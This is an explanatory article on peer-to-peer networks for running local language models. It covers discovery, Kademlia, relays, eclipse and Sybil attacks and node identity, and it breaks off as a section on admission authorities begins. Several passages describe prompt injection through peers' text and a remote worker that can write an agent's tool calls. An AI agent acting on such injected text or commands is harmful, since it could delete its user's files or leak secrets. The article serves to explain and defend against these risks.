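# Peer-to-peer networks of local language models: discovery, trust and safety

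## What a peer-to-peer network of local models is

A peer-to-peer network of local language models is a group of computers, usually belonging to several people, that run language models for one another without going through a company's data centre. A local model is a language model whose weights run on a machine its user controls. Each machine in the network, together with its software and models, is a node, and the other nodes are its peers. The requester is the node that asks for an output, and the worker is the node that computes it. Most programs for running these networks let a node be both. A closed network admits nodes by invitation, while an open network admits any node that runs the software.

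Volunteers have run networks of this kind since 2022. Most of the current ones started later, and nearly everything known about them comes from their developers.

### Models, keys and hashes

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. If the developer publishes them for anyone to download, the model has open weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are short strings, often a word or part of one. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before it, which are called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers. The software turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

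The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the reply. Agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as files, commands or messages, fill it quickly. SwarmLLM, one of the programs for building these networks, has a default context window of 8,192 tokens. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, needs about 14,600 tokens for its opening turn, before the user types anything, so a SwarmLLM node rejects the request until its owner raises the limit.

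Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 16 bits each, the 176 billion weights of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, take up 352 GB. At 4 bits they would take up 88 GB, still too much for most laptops. Mid-sized models become manageable when quantised. Qwen2.5-32B, with about 32 billion weights, is a download of about 20 GB in Block's *Mesh LLM*, or roughly 5 bits per weight. In *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026), ggml-org lists quantisation as one of the things that let its engine run on consumer machines. Several peer-to-peer programs, including Mesh LLM, build on that engine.

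Nodes also use public-key cryptography to tell one another apart. Each node generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. It can sign a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Files can be checked with a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute. Changing one byte of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Every SwarmLLM release comes with such a hash so that users can check what they downloaded. These checks don't show whether a message is true or a file is safe.

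### What the nodes pass to one another

In split inference, several nodes run one model together. Each node holds some of the model's layers and passes its activations to the next, so no node needs enough memory for the whole model. A node in the middle of the chain receives numbers rather than text, which gives the requester some privacy, though how much is disputed. If that node alters the numbers, either deliberately or because of a faulty graphics card, every later layer builds on the altered values, and the requester sees only the final text.

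A node can instead send a peer the whole prompt and receive a whole answer. This is simpler and faster, but it lets the worker's owner read both, and the requester cannot easily tell from the answer which model wrote it. The risk is greater when the requester is an agent, because the model writes the agent's commands as tool calls and the surrounding software carries them out. A worker that supplies the model for someone else's agent can therefore write that agent's next command.

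Agents on different nodes can also send each other messages. iroh's September 2026 post *Buzz* mentions "roam", an optional feature of the open-source agent goose that lets agents exchange cards and then talk directly. Each side runs a model it chooses. The receiver does not depend on the sender's computation, but it does depend on how its own model handles a stranger's text. A model may follow an instruction it was only meant to read, a failure called prompt injection. If the model has tools, it can then delete a file or leak a password.

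### Mesh LLM

Mesh LLM, an open-source program that engineers at the payments company Block work on, supports both split inference and whole requests. Its makers also advertise it for agents that coordinate by gossip, where each node passes information to a few others until all have it. Neale (2026), one of its developers, called it "a pretty early-stage project" in April of that year in *Mesh LLM in goose*.

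A user starts the program and gets an address on their own machine that accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's programming interface. Chat programs and agents written for that format work unchanged and use the same address whichever machine does the computing. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes three routes a request can take. If the user's own machine has the model, it runs there. If a peer has it loaded, the program forwards the request to that peer and returns the answer. If the model is too big for any single machine, the program divides its layers into consecutive blocks and gives each node one block, so the first machine might hold the bottom sixteen layers and a second the next sixteen. McKelvey writes on the blog of iroh, whose networking library connects the nodes, so this is a supplier's description of a customer. Every node, including those that only send requests, has a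 public key that serves as its address. McKelvey says there is no central server, but the project runs two relays in different regions to carry traffic between nodes that cannot reach each other directly.

The hard case is splitting a model across nodes, which Mesh LLM's developer explains step by step in the Conffab talk *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?*. The nodes use gossip to work out how many layers each can handle, and each downloads only its own part. The prompt then goes through all the stages so that each can fill its cache, which stores intermediate results so it doesn't have to process the prompt again. To generate the reply, the activations for one token pass from stage to stage, the last stage outputs a token, and that token goes back to the first stage. Each token therefore incurs the network delay once per hop. With four nodes and 20 milliseconds a hop, the delay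 alone is 80 milliseconds a token, which caps the reply at about 12 tokens a second, even without counting computation time. To get around this limit, a small, fast model near the first stage guesses up to eight or so tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses together in one trip.

It is less clear how well this works outside a single building. Block's *Buzz* reports that the largest models the project has run have around 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters, but it gives no speeds. The developer reports good results over ordinary Ethernet and worse results over networks that cross state lines.

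Block's README describes another way to divide mixture-of-experts models, which use only some groups of weights, called experts, for any given token. Each node can keep a common core plus a share of the experts and answer without contacting its peers. In the Conffab talk, the developer warns that a model divided this way can behave oddly and forget basic facts. Without anyone having lied, the node is then answering under the full model's name while holding only part of the model.

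A user who specifies a model when starting the program gets a private network, which other people can join only with the invite token the program prints. Adding one option publishes the network to a directory, where strangers can find it. Groups of friends can also give their network a name. In Block's example, everyone runs the same command with the name "poker-night"; the first machine creates the network and the rest find it. The program always publishes named networks to the directory, so strangers can find this one too, although it sounds private. In the terms above, only the network with an invite token is closed.

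Newcomers who run the command at the top of the instructions join the public mesh, which Block offers only on a best-effort basis. The developer says that thousands of machines sometimes join at once, which he attributes to somebody attacking the mesh or "being silly buggers". The program can also start an agent, such as goose, directly. If no mesh is running on the machine, the program joins one automatically, and if the user has not chosen a model, it picks the strongest one on the mesh that can call tools. This is convenient, but someone who accepts the defaults may have an agent on their laptop taking commands from a machine they know nothing about.

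Buzz, Block's workspace for people and agents, instead bases access on membership: anyone the community has admitted to its channels can also share in its computing if they opt in. Block warns that the owner of the machine providing the compute can see the prompts and that the requester has to trust the results, and it advises users to "share compute with people you trust."

### Petals and its successors

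In 2022, anyone could download open models such as BLOOM or OPT-175B, but few researchers had hardware that could run them. Keeping the weights in ordinary memory and feeding them to the graphics card piece by piece was too slow for conversation. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by letting each user load some of a model's layers and connect to others who were serving the rest. Willison (2023) tried it that January, downloading 8 GB of BLOOM's 352 GB, and found that it worked as advertised.

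Petals still has a website, which advertises up to 6 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Development seems to have stopped. The last code change listed in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects, was on 7 September 2024. Kitzberger (2026) lists the need for manual setup among Petals' limitations in *An Architecture for Web-Based Distributed LLM Inference*, a thesis from Vienna.

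Developers of the newer programs have put much of their effort into removing that setup. SwarmLLM, which its makers label alpha software, joins an open network on first run and chains peers together to serve models too large for any one of them. Its makers report running a 14-billion-parameter model across three machines on two continents. A different project with the same name, at swarmllm.ai, runs in browser tabs. Pierre's *AI Without Servers* describes a demonstration there in which a MacBook and an iPhone shared a 27-billion-parameter model. LocalAI, a server for running models on one's own hardware, has a peer-to-peer mode in which all machines used to share a single token. Local Model Watch's *LocalAI v5.1.0リリース* (2026) reports that the release of 29 November 2026 replaced the token with a one-time invitation for each machine, so an owner can now shut out one node without disturbing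 the others.

### Why people build them

The most solid reason to use such a network is memory. The best open models have grown faster than laptops have. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) relays Meta's statement that the model can run on two linked Mac Studios with up to 512 GB of memory each. These are among the largest desktop machines Apple sells, and two of them hold little more than one byte per weight. Someone who owns both can run the model without trusting anyone else, while someone who owns neither can do without it, rent it from a company, or borrow memory from other people. Mesh LLM's developer says he began with people who would borrow memory in mind, after meeting goose users in fields such as chemical engineering whose laptops had 4 GB.

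Cost comes up nearly as often. Hardware that sits idle at night is already paid for, and its owner pays no fee per token. McKelvey emphasizes this but gives no figures, and electricity and wear still cost money. Belshaw and Watson (2026) planned to run one model across a group's computers with the swarmllm.ai software. They say in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* that this arrangement does not make AI free of energy use or supply chains.

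The remaining motive is control. A company that rents out a model can change or withdraw it, and it receives every prompt. When people run a model on their own machines, the weights don't change until somebody replaces them, and the prompts stay on those machines. Both advantages weaken when a request goes to a peer, whose owner can also change the model and read the prompt. Unlike a company, a stranger on a public mesh may have no contract with the user and no reputation to lose.

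### Six nodes and one document

Suppose that node A is a laptop with a small model and an agent that can read files and run commands. Nodes B, C and D belong to friends of A's owner, and E and F belong to strangers. A's owner wants to work through a long document, such as a lease, but the small model keeps losing track of the text, so A asks its peers for help. It might send the whole text to B, which has a better model loaded, or split a still larger model by layers across A, C and D. On an open network, E might offer to answer, and F's agent might send unsolicited comments.

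A's owner would naturally say "I trust this peer" about B, and perhaps about E after a few good answers. The sentence combines five claims, any of which can be false while the rest are true.

1. Who it is. The node that answers as B really holds B's private key, and the key really belongs to the friend.
2. What it keeps secret. B's owner, and any software on B, will not read the lease for their own purposes, store it or pass it on.
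3. What it computed. The model that A asked for, in full and at the stated precision, produced this answer from this prompt. B's key cannot show that, since the same key would sign the output of a cheaper model.
4. Whether its answer is true. A model that B ran exactly as promised can still misread the notice period.
5. Whether its text is safe to act on. An accurate summary of the lease can carry one extra line that A's agent takes for a command, and A's agent can run commands.

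## How nodes find one another

Before laptop A can get help with the lease, its software has to solve three problems that people usually group together as "connecting". Discovery is learning that another node exists and how to address it. Reachability is getting packets to that address. Admission is getting the other node to accept the sender. A might know B's address but be unable to reach it because a home router blocks the connection, or it might reach a stranger's node and be rejected. McKelvey separates these jobs in Mesh LLM, where iroh's library opens the connection and Mesh LLM's own code controls which nodes get in.

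### Local broadcast and invite tokens

Inside one building, a node can find its peers without a server. With multicast DNS (mDNS), it sends a query to an address on which devices on the local network listen, and every node that offers the service replies with its own address. According to SwarmLLM's *Networking & Discovery*, this takes seconds. *MeshMind* (Rathod, Londhe and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler broadcast for sharing models on a local network. Every 30 seconds, each node broadcasts its identifier, its address and whether it hosts a model, and the others drop it from their lists if they receive nothing from it for 60 seconds. The nodes sign these messages with a secret that all members share, so a visitor's laptop can receive the broadcasts but can't join.

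Home routers don't normally pass broadcasts on to the internet, so discovery by broadcast only finds nodes on the same local network. In a student residence or a café, many strangers share that network.

Between homes, people can pass the address along by hand, as they do with Mesh LLM's invite token. An issue in the code repository of obol-stack, a separate project that considered building on Mesh LLM, describes the token as an encoded form of the first machine's network address. The same string therefore lets a machine find the network and join it. Anyone who gets hold of the string can use it, including everyone in a group chat where a friend pasted it.

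SwarmLLM encrypts the address inside its invite codes, but the documented format begins each code with what appears to be the decryption key. If so, anyone who has the code can read the address. According to its developers, mcpmesh, a program for sharing tools rather than models, uses invites that expire and work only once by default. The person sending the invite and the person receiving it also compare a short code aloud, which is meant to reveal whether someone altered the invite on the way.

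### Bootstrap nodes, gossip and directories

A new node on an open network has nobody to send it a token, so developers usually write the address of a first contact, called a bootstrap node, into the program. SwarmLLM comes with one such address and uses it to join the public network on first run. After that, a node depends less on the bootstrap node because it has other ways to find peers. Whenever two SwarmLLM nodes connect, they exchange up to 20 peers they know, and each node saves up to 200 peers to disk every five minutes so it can reconnect to them directly after a restart.

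Nodes then keep one another up to date by gossip, with each node passing news to a few others. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 cloud machines that trained an image classifier together, with each node passing news to six others. If every node that has the news passes it to six more in each round, at most 7 nodes have it after one round, 49 after two and 343 after three, so reaching all 1,000 takes at least four rounds. In their deployment, news reached 99% of the nodes in about 6 seconds within one cloud and about 10 seconds across several.

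Mesh LLM nodes also gossip about peers that have gone offline. If a node accepts such a report without trying the peer itself, any neighbour can get a rival removed from the node's peer list by falsely reporting it offline. The absence of an announcement is equally unreliable as evidence, because a bug can stop announcements from being sent. SwarmLLM's developers once left a message type out of the code that broadcasts gossip, and every announcement of that type was lost without an error until they ran two nodes together and noticed.

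Finding a whole network, rather than a node within one, requires some kind of public directory. mesh-llm's project page names Nostr, an open protocol in which people post signed messages to servers that store and distribute them. Nostr calls these servers relays, but they are unrelated to the relays that carry traffic between nodes. According to the obol-stack issue, a Mesh LLM listing contains the network's models, graphics memory, number of nodes and invite token. Anyone who reads the directory therefore gets the token of every network published there.

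This also affects named networks such as "poker-night". According to the obol-stack issue, their identifiers are a hash of the name and the publisher's Nostr key, so two groups that pick the same name get different identifiers. But the command in Block's README contains only the name, not the key, so someone trying to join their friends' "poker-night" could join a stranger's network of the same name instead.

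### Kademlia

Nodes can also keep the directory themselves. A distributed hash table spreads the directory's entries over all the nodes, with a few copies of each, and every node uses the same rule to work out which nodes hold an entry. An entry might list the nodes that have a certain model. SwarmLLM looks up peers, models and pieces of models using Kademlia, the best-known design, which Maymounkov and Mazières published in 2002.

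Every Kademlia node has an identifier of 160 bits, which in the original design it picks at random. Every entry has a key of the same length, for example a hash of the model's name, and the entry lives on the nodes whose identifiers are closest to that key. Closeness here has nothing to do with geography. The distance between two identifiers x and y is their bitwise exclusive or, XOR, read as a number:

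d(x, y) = x ⊕ y

The XOR of two node IDs has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. For example, 0011 and 0101 differ in the two middle bits, which gives 0110, a distance of 6 in decimal. A difference in the first bit adds more to the distance than differences in all the later bits combined, so nodes whose IDs share many opening bits are close. The distance is also the same in both directions, so the nodes that contact a given node are spread across the same distances as those it needs in its own list. It can therefore fill the list from its incoming traffic.

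A node sorts its contacts into lists called buckets, one for each range of distances from 2^i up to 2^(i+1). Each bucket holds at most k contacts, and the paper suggests k = 20. About half of the network falls in the farthest range and a quarter in the next, so a node's buckets hold a tiny share of the distant nodes and nearly all of its closest neighbours.

Suppose node 0011 is looking up the entry with key 1110, which is 13 away. The node's farthest bucket contains 1000, which is 6 from the key. Node 1000 has 1100 among its contacts, at distance 2, and 1100 has 1111, at distance 1. Each step matches at least one more leading bit of the key, which at least halves the range in which the target can lie. A lookup among n nodes therefore takes at most about log₂(n) steps, or about 20 for a million nodes. Maymounkov and Mazières' own implementation settles five bits per step, which would reduce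 that to about four. The searching node also queries several contacts at once, typically three, so that one unresponsive machine doesn't delay the search.

Every hour, nodes republish the entries they hold, and an entry expires after a day unless its original publisher renews it. This suits a network of laptops that often join and leave. But the proof assumes that nodes reply honestly. A hostile node can answer a lookup by naming only other hostile nodes, and if nodes choose their own identifiers, an attacker can choose some next to the key for a popular model. Jia and colleagues compute the identifier from the node's public key, so the attacker has to generate public keys until one gives an identifier close enough to the model's key. In a network of a million nodes, finding an identifier closer than every honest node's takes about a million attempts, which a laptop can make in minutes.

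Kademlia finds an exact key, but A's owner may want any peer that knows something about leases. *ZeroRAG* (Neague, Pires and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for that kind of search, in which the nodes hold documents rather than models. Each peer sends its neighbours lists of numbers that summarise what its documents are about, and a query moves toward the summaries that resemble it most. In one test, 99% of queries found the best document after contacting at most 13 peers. The network offers no guarantee like Kademlia's, and *ZeroRAG* warns that the summaries and queries can reveal information even when a peer withholds its documents.

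### Home routers and relays

Even with E's address, A may be unable to connect. The devices in a home usually share one public internet address. When a laptop sends a packet out, the router records the destination and lets the reply back in. It drops other incoming packets because it has no record of which device they are for. If A and E are in different homes, each router discards the first packet from the other node.

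SwarmLLM first tries to open a port on the router, which only some routers allow. If that fails, it tries hole-punching. Both nodes contact a helper on the public internet, which sends each of them the address and port from which the other's packets arrive. They then send packets to each other at nearly the same time. Each router has just recorded an outgoing packet to the other side, so it treats the incoming packet as a reply and lets it through. Hole-punching fails with routers that use a different outside port for every destination, because the port the helper passed on is then wrong.

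In that case all traffic between them goes through a relay, such as the two that Mesh LLM's developers run. mcpmesh, which is built on the same library, uses iroh's public relays unless the owner sets up private ones. Some programs also need a server to look up a node's current network address from its public key. A node running mlx-go-iroh (2026), a Go package for building such networks, is visible only on its local network by default, and it needs a lookup server before someone elsewhere can reach it by key alone.

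### "No central server"

McKelvey's phrase is accurate for the computing in Mesh LLM but less accurate for the connections. No company machine runs the models or assigns the jobs, and two friends on the same home network can use an invite token without outside help. But if both relays went down, only nodes with a direct path would stay connected. If the directory servers went down, existing networks would keep working, but newcomers could no longer find a public one. Nostr reduces this risk a little because anyone can run a server and a publisher can post the same listing to several.

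The operators of these helper machines never compute an answer, but they do have some power over who meets whom.

| Party | What its operator can see | What its operator can block or favour |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap node | Each newcomer's internet address and when it joined | The peers that a newcomer hears about first |
| Directory server | The listings, and the addresses of people who fetch them | The networks that newcomers can find |
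| Relay | Which nodes exchange traffic, when and how much, but not the encrypted contents | Traffic between nodes that have no direct path |
| Gossip neighbour or Kademlia node | The announcements and lookups that reach it | The news it repeats and the peers it names in replies |

A relay operator can favour some nodes over others in ways that are hard to detect. According to Block's README, Mesh LLM splits models only among peers with a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds or less. An operator can push a node over that limit by slightly delaying its packets, which excludes it from the shared work, and the delay would look like an ordinary bad connection. The README also says the default command joins "the best public mesh". If "best" depends on figures in the listing, a publisher can raise the network's rank by entering better figures.

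### What a node announces

A Mesh LLM node announces its models, graphics hardware, network delay and capabilities. According to the obol-stack issue, the receiving node checks the sender's identity against the encrypted connection. This check establishes which key sent the announcement, but provides no evidence that the machine has the memory or the model.

A node can benefit from announcing false information. According to the README, the node with the most graphics memory coordinates a split model. If the network relies on nodes to report their own memory, a node can get that role by overstating it. Nodes also share which models people are requesting, and idle machines load those models. An attacker could report false demand and keep other people's machines busy loading models that nobody wants.

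Delay is easier to check. A can send E an unpredictable number and time how long E takes to return it. E can make itself look farther away by waiting, but not closer, because it can't return the number before receiving it. To check hardware, Jia and colleagues gave each node a surprise computing task of about 10 seconds, which a machine without a working graphics card should fail. Passing shows that the node could reach a fast card at that moment, but the node may still answer the next request with a smaller model than the one it advertised.

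### Eclipse attacks

In an eclipse attack, hostile nodes fill a victim's list of peers until the victim has no honest contact left. Suppose A joins an open network and its first contact is F, whose owner has created a few hundred fake nodes (Sybil identities) on one machine. When A asks for peers, F sends a list of 20 fake nodes. With SwarmLLM's limits and no further checks, ten such lists would fill A's saved cache of 200, and A would return to the same false peers after every restart. The network looks busy to A's owner, but F's owner decides which models appear in it and receives every prompt. If A asks three peers the same question to compare their answers, F's owner supplies all three answers.

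One defence is to enter by several routes, since the attacker then has to control all of them. SwarmLLM lists five "independent" ways of finding peers: local broadcast, the saved cache, invite codes, exchange between peers and Kademlia. They are not fully independent, because the cache and the exchange only pass on contacts that a node or its peers made earlier. An invite from a friend gives better protection here, since F's owner can't forge B's key, and A has at least one honest source of information as long as it can reach B.

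SwarmLLM also checks whether nodes have neighbouring internet addresses. When more than five share a block of 256 addresses, it raises its rate of spot checks from 5% to 25% and lowers their trust scores. This makes it harder to run hundreds of fake nodes from one rack. An attacker can avoid the check by renting machines from several companies, and six honest students on one campus network may trigger it.

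Kademlia's own protection is to replace contacts slowly. When a bucket is full and a new node turns up, the bucket's owner pings the contact it has gone longest without hearing from. If that contact answers, it stays and the new node is not added. Maymounkov and Mazières chose this rule after studying Gnutella, a file-sharing network, where the longer a node had been online, the more likely it was to stay another hour. They point out that the rule also stops an attacker from displacing a node's contacts by flooding the network with new nodes. It does little for a node that has just joined, because its buckets are still empty, and it also protects an attacker who gets in early and stays online.

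After each query in ZeroRAG, the peer that asked connects to whichever peer returned the best result and, if its list is full, drops its oldest connection. This improves the search, but a hostile peer with attractive results could displace old contacts one query at a time. Neague and colleagues leave eclipse and Sybil attacks out of their study and cite other work on choosing random peers, which they say can overcome such attacks after a few minutes.

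Jia and colleagues combine slow replacement with reputation. Every node has a score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and a newcomer can replace an incumbent in a full bucket only if its score is higher by more than 0.15. A fresh identity can therefore displace only peers that have fallen below 0.35. Honest nodes in their test rose above 0.85 after about 50 rounds, at which point no newcomer can displace them, because it would need a score above 1. An attacker who behaves well for the first 50 rounds gains the same protection, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse this strategy. Their experiments with fake identities measured voting rather than peer lists, so they did not test whether the replacement rule stops an eclipse attack. The scores also come from a public set of labelled images, and a network that answers open-ended questions has no comparable set of correct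 answers.

All of these rules disadvantage honest newcomers. In Jia and colleagues' system, a new node cannot coordinate work or take part in the most important votes for its first 100 cycles. AI Horde, a volunteer network that also serves language models, is stricter, according to one user in a forum discussion of McKelvey's post. A worker there reportedly needs a week of total running time before it counts as trusted, and requesters can choose to use only trusted workers. A good machine that runs around the clock, but only at weekends, would need four weekends to become trusted.

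### Ollama servers on the open internet

Some machines become discoverable without joining a peer-to-peer network. Ollama, a popular program for running local models, by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner who changes one setting, perhaps to use the model from a phone, can open it to the internet. Scanning companies find these servers by trying internet addresses one after another, and attackers can do the same. Unless the owner has added a password or a firewall, anyone who finds the server can use it.

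SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint survey with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, spanning most of 2025, the researchers found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* adds that about 30% were in China and just over 20% in the United States. Most hosts came and went, and more than a third appeared in only one observation. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. Anyone looking for free computing would want to use these persistent hosts, whose owners would pay for the electricity.

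The hosts had many different operators but ran much the same software. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count the researchers made. Formats with 4 bits per weight made up 72% of those they saw, and one of these formats appeared on 48% of hosts. An attack that works on one of these models would probably work on thousands of machines, and the models are also likely to make the same mistakes (correlated errors).

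SentinelLABS treats tool calling on exposed, poorly protected servers as the most serious risk, because a model with tools can carry out privileged operations as well as write text. Over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling. Ollama applies that label to models that can write tool calls, but the program that sent the request has to run them. A stranger who reaches such a server can therefore use the model but can't necessarily run commands on the machine. The number of hosts that connect a model to files or commands is probably lower, and it can't be determined from a list of model capabilities. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions that remove a model's safety limits. It could count only the instructions that servers disclosed, so the true number may be higher.

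The total needs similar care. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts running Ollama on a single day in September. Many of those in Amazon's network ran 49 or more services, which is typical of honeypots, decoy machines that security teams set up to attract attackers. Removing the suspicious hosts left about 10,600. Censys sent each remaining host two harmless questions, and only about 1,500 answered at least one, though some of the others may just have been slow.

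These numbers are consistent with the 175,108, which accumulated over 293 days. Home connections often change their public address, so the larger figure can include the same machine several times. It may also include decoys, since SentinelLABS reports no comparable filter for them. Scans can undercount too, because they miss servers behind a firewall. A scan that checked only Ollama's usual port would have missed over a quarter of the servers Censys found.

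A scan also can't show whether an owner opened the server on purpose. It yields an address and the name of the internet provider, and SentinelLABS couldn't identify the type of network for 16% to 19% of hosts. People who want to warn the owner often have no one to contact, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for these machines.

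## What a node's identity proves

A node's public key stays the same when its laptop moves from home to a café, unlike the internet address of an Ollama host. But the key only identifies the node. When node B connects to node A, A's software has to know which node B claims to be (identification), check that claim (authentication) and decide what B may do (authorisation).

Some programs never check a node's claimed identity. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes software that runs several agents in sequence and identifies each one by its position. If a call fails, the software resends the request to the same position and accepts whatever process answers. In 45 recorded runs, agents repeated tool calls after errors without verifying that they had reached the same endpoint. If an attacker's process answers the retry, the software passes on its output as the agent's.

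Authorisation is just as easy to leave out. An open network that accepts any valid key has authenticated every node and excluded nobody.

### A handshake

Suppose A saved B's public key last month, and a node now connects and claims to be B. Programs differ in the details, but a modern handshake goes roughly like this:

1. Each node generates a temporary key pair for this one connection and sends the public half, along with a fresh random number.
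2. From these, both nodes compute the same secret and use it to encrypt everything that follows.
3. B signs a hash of all the messages so far with its permanent private key, and A checks the signature with the public key it saved.
4. A signs in the same way, and B checks.

F can't reuse a signature it recorded yesterday, because that signature covers yesterday's random numbers. F also can't read the traffic by sitting between A and B, because it would have to replace both temporary keys with its own, and B's signature would then cover different messages from the ones A received. If F passes everything along unchanged, it only relays traffic it can't read.

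A successful handshake proves that someone with access to B's private key took part in the connection. If A has encountered that key before, A can also link the current answer to those earlier dealings.

The handshake doesn't prove who owns the key. When A first meets B, A has no earlier key to compare with the one it receives, so a key sent under the name "B" could belong to F. Friends can rule this out by reading a fingerprint of the key to each other over the phone. The handshake also doesn't prove which model is running. B's owner may have bad intentions, or B's laptop may be infected with malware without the owner intending any harm. Malware that can use B's private key will pass the handshake. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code a machine is running, can reduce this risk.

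Two keys also don't show that there are two people or even two machines, because F's owner can generate a thousand key pairs in about a second.

### Tying a key to an owner

An invite token shows that whoever holds the joining key also had the token. If A's owner sent the token to one friend, the key is probably that friend's, but the friend may have forwarded the token to someone else. One-time invitations, like those LocalAI now issues, at least stop several people from joining with the same invitation.

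Someone with several machines can use one owner key to sign each machine's key. Peers who already know the owner key can then accept a new laptop without another phone call. According to McKelvey, Mesh LLM has a separate channel for ownership claims. SwarmLLM lets people group their devices into pools, with two signatures on each invitation. A could also use owner signatures to recognize that three answers came from one person's machines, but only if the owner chose to disclose the connection. F's owner can leave the signatures off and present three peers that seem unrelated. A stolen owner key is also more useful to a thief than a machine's key, because the thief can use it to add machines of their own.

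In a web of trust, people vouch for one another's keys. Users of PGP, an email encryption program from the 1990s, sign a key after checking whose it is. A might then accept E's key if B and C have both signed it. The signatures show only that B and C believe the key belongs to E's owner, though people easily mistake them for evidence that the owner is honest. The method also depends on how carefully B and C checked.

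Decentralised identifiers, which the web standards body W3C standardised in 2022, let an owner change keys and keep the same name, because the identifier points to a document that lists the current public keys. If that document is on a website, whoever controls the domain can replace the keys. In the simplest variant, however, the identifier is an encoding of the key, so the owner can't change one without the other. Anyone can create these identifiers in bulk, so on their own they prove no more than keys do. The extra evidence comes from credentials, which are statements signed by an issuer, such as a university confirming that the holder is a student. A credential is only as reliable as the issuer's checks, and A has to decide which issuers to believe.

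The newer standards for agents have the same limit. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations. *AgentValve* (2026) names it as one of several standards that let agents trade without a central operator's permission. ERC-8004 lists manipulation through Sybil identities as a security risk. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that existing work has not fully addressed how to tie an agent verifiably to its user, its code and whoever is responsible for it. An agent on E can therefore have a registered name and a long record, and A's owner may still not know whom to hold responsible for a deleted file.

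### Lost and stolen keys

A private key is often just a file, and someone who copies it can pass the handshake as B. B keeps working, so its owner may never notice. Changing keys regularly (rotation) limits how long a stolen copy is useful, but peers need a way to recognise the genuine replacement. B can use the old key to sign a message naming the new one, but a thief with the old key can sign a message naming a different key. Both messages are valid, and A can't tell from the signatures which one B's owner wrote. Accepting the first to arrive doesn't solve this, because gossip reaches different nodes in different orders and the thief chooses when to act.

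Keeping the owner key offline helps, because a thief who steals the laptop doesn't get the key that approves replacements. If the owner key is also lost or stolen, B's owner has to phone everyone.

Revoking a key means getting peers to stop accepting it, and without a central authority it is hard to decide who may do that. If a revocation must be signed by the key itself, someone who loses a laptop holding the only copy can't revoke it. PGP users deal with this by signing a revocation in advance and storing it elsewhere. If a handful of peers can revoke a key by agreement, one person can create that many peers and use them to expel someone else's.

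Node A may also never receive a revocation, either because it was offline or because an attacker who controls all of its contacts withheld it in an eclipse attack. If none arrives, A can't determine whether one was issued.

Expiry dates avoid this problem because a credential stops working unless the issuer renews it. Suppose credentials last 24 hours and a thief copies both the key and the credential an hour after a renewal. Even if the issuer finds out at once and refuses to renew, the copy works for another 23 hours. Shorter lifetimes reduce the damage but require the issuer to be available more often. Six friends can manage without an issuer if each keeps a list of accepted keys and deletes B's when its owner calls, but this doesn't work for strangers on an open network, who don't have each other's phone numbers.

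### Douceur's argument

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has had more than 1.5 million agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't necessarily dishonest, but it makes the number of agents a very poor measure of the number of independent participants.

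*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that, without an authority, a large network of strangers can't prevent one participant from posing as many. The argument holds even when every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else's traffic, and cryptography works.

A node can observe other machines only through the messages they send. To determine whether two identities belong to different machines, it can rely on a trusted authority, its own tests, or reports from identities it has already accepted.

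A's own tests can only measure resources, because two machines can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one machine couldn't do alone. If F has ρ times the resources of the weakest machine that the network wants to admit, F can pass the test ρ times over. For example, if an old laptop must be able to pass and F has a graphics card 50 times as fast, F gets 50 identities.

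A also has to test all the newcomers at the same time. If it tests them one by one, F can pass as the first, free its graphics card, pass as the second, and so on without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because A can give each identity a large unique file and keep asking for random excerpts. But this works only if the files take up most of each machine's disk, which leaves little room for anything else.

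Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers brings back the same difficulties. Suppose A accepts any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for. Once F's owner has q identities in the network, those identities can vouch for any number of others. Even a single weak machine can gain extra identities if honest nodes run their tests at different times. It can present a different identity to each group of q honest nodes, and each group will vouch for the identity it tested. With 60 honest nodes and q = 5, the machine can get 12 identities accepted.

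Douceur concludes that the network would need machines with nearly equal resources, tests that all nodes take at the same time, and a rule that each identity be vouched for by more nodes than are faulty. He considers these conditions unrealistic at a large scale. A network of laptops that join and leave, some with old processors and others with new graphics cards, doesn't meet them.

The argument applies to strangers, not to B, because A's owner knows B's owner and can phone them. It also matters only when A relies on the number of peers, for example by asking several to do the same job or adding up their ratings. If A can check an answer itself, the number of identities the worker has doesn't matter.

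### An admission authority

The most direct response is to accept an authority. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Although this network trained a model rather than answering requests, it also had to admit strangers.

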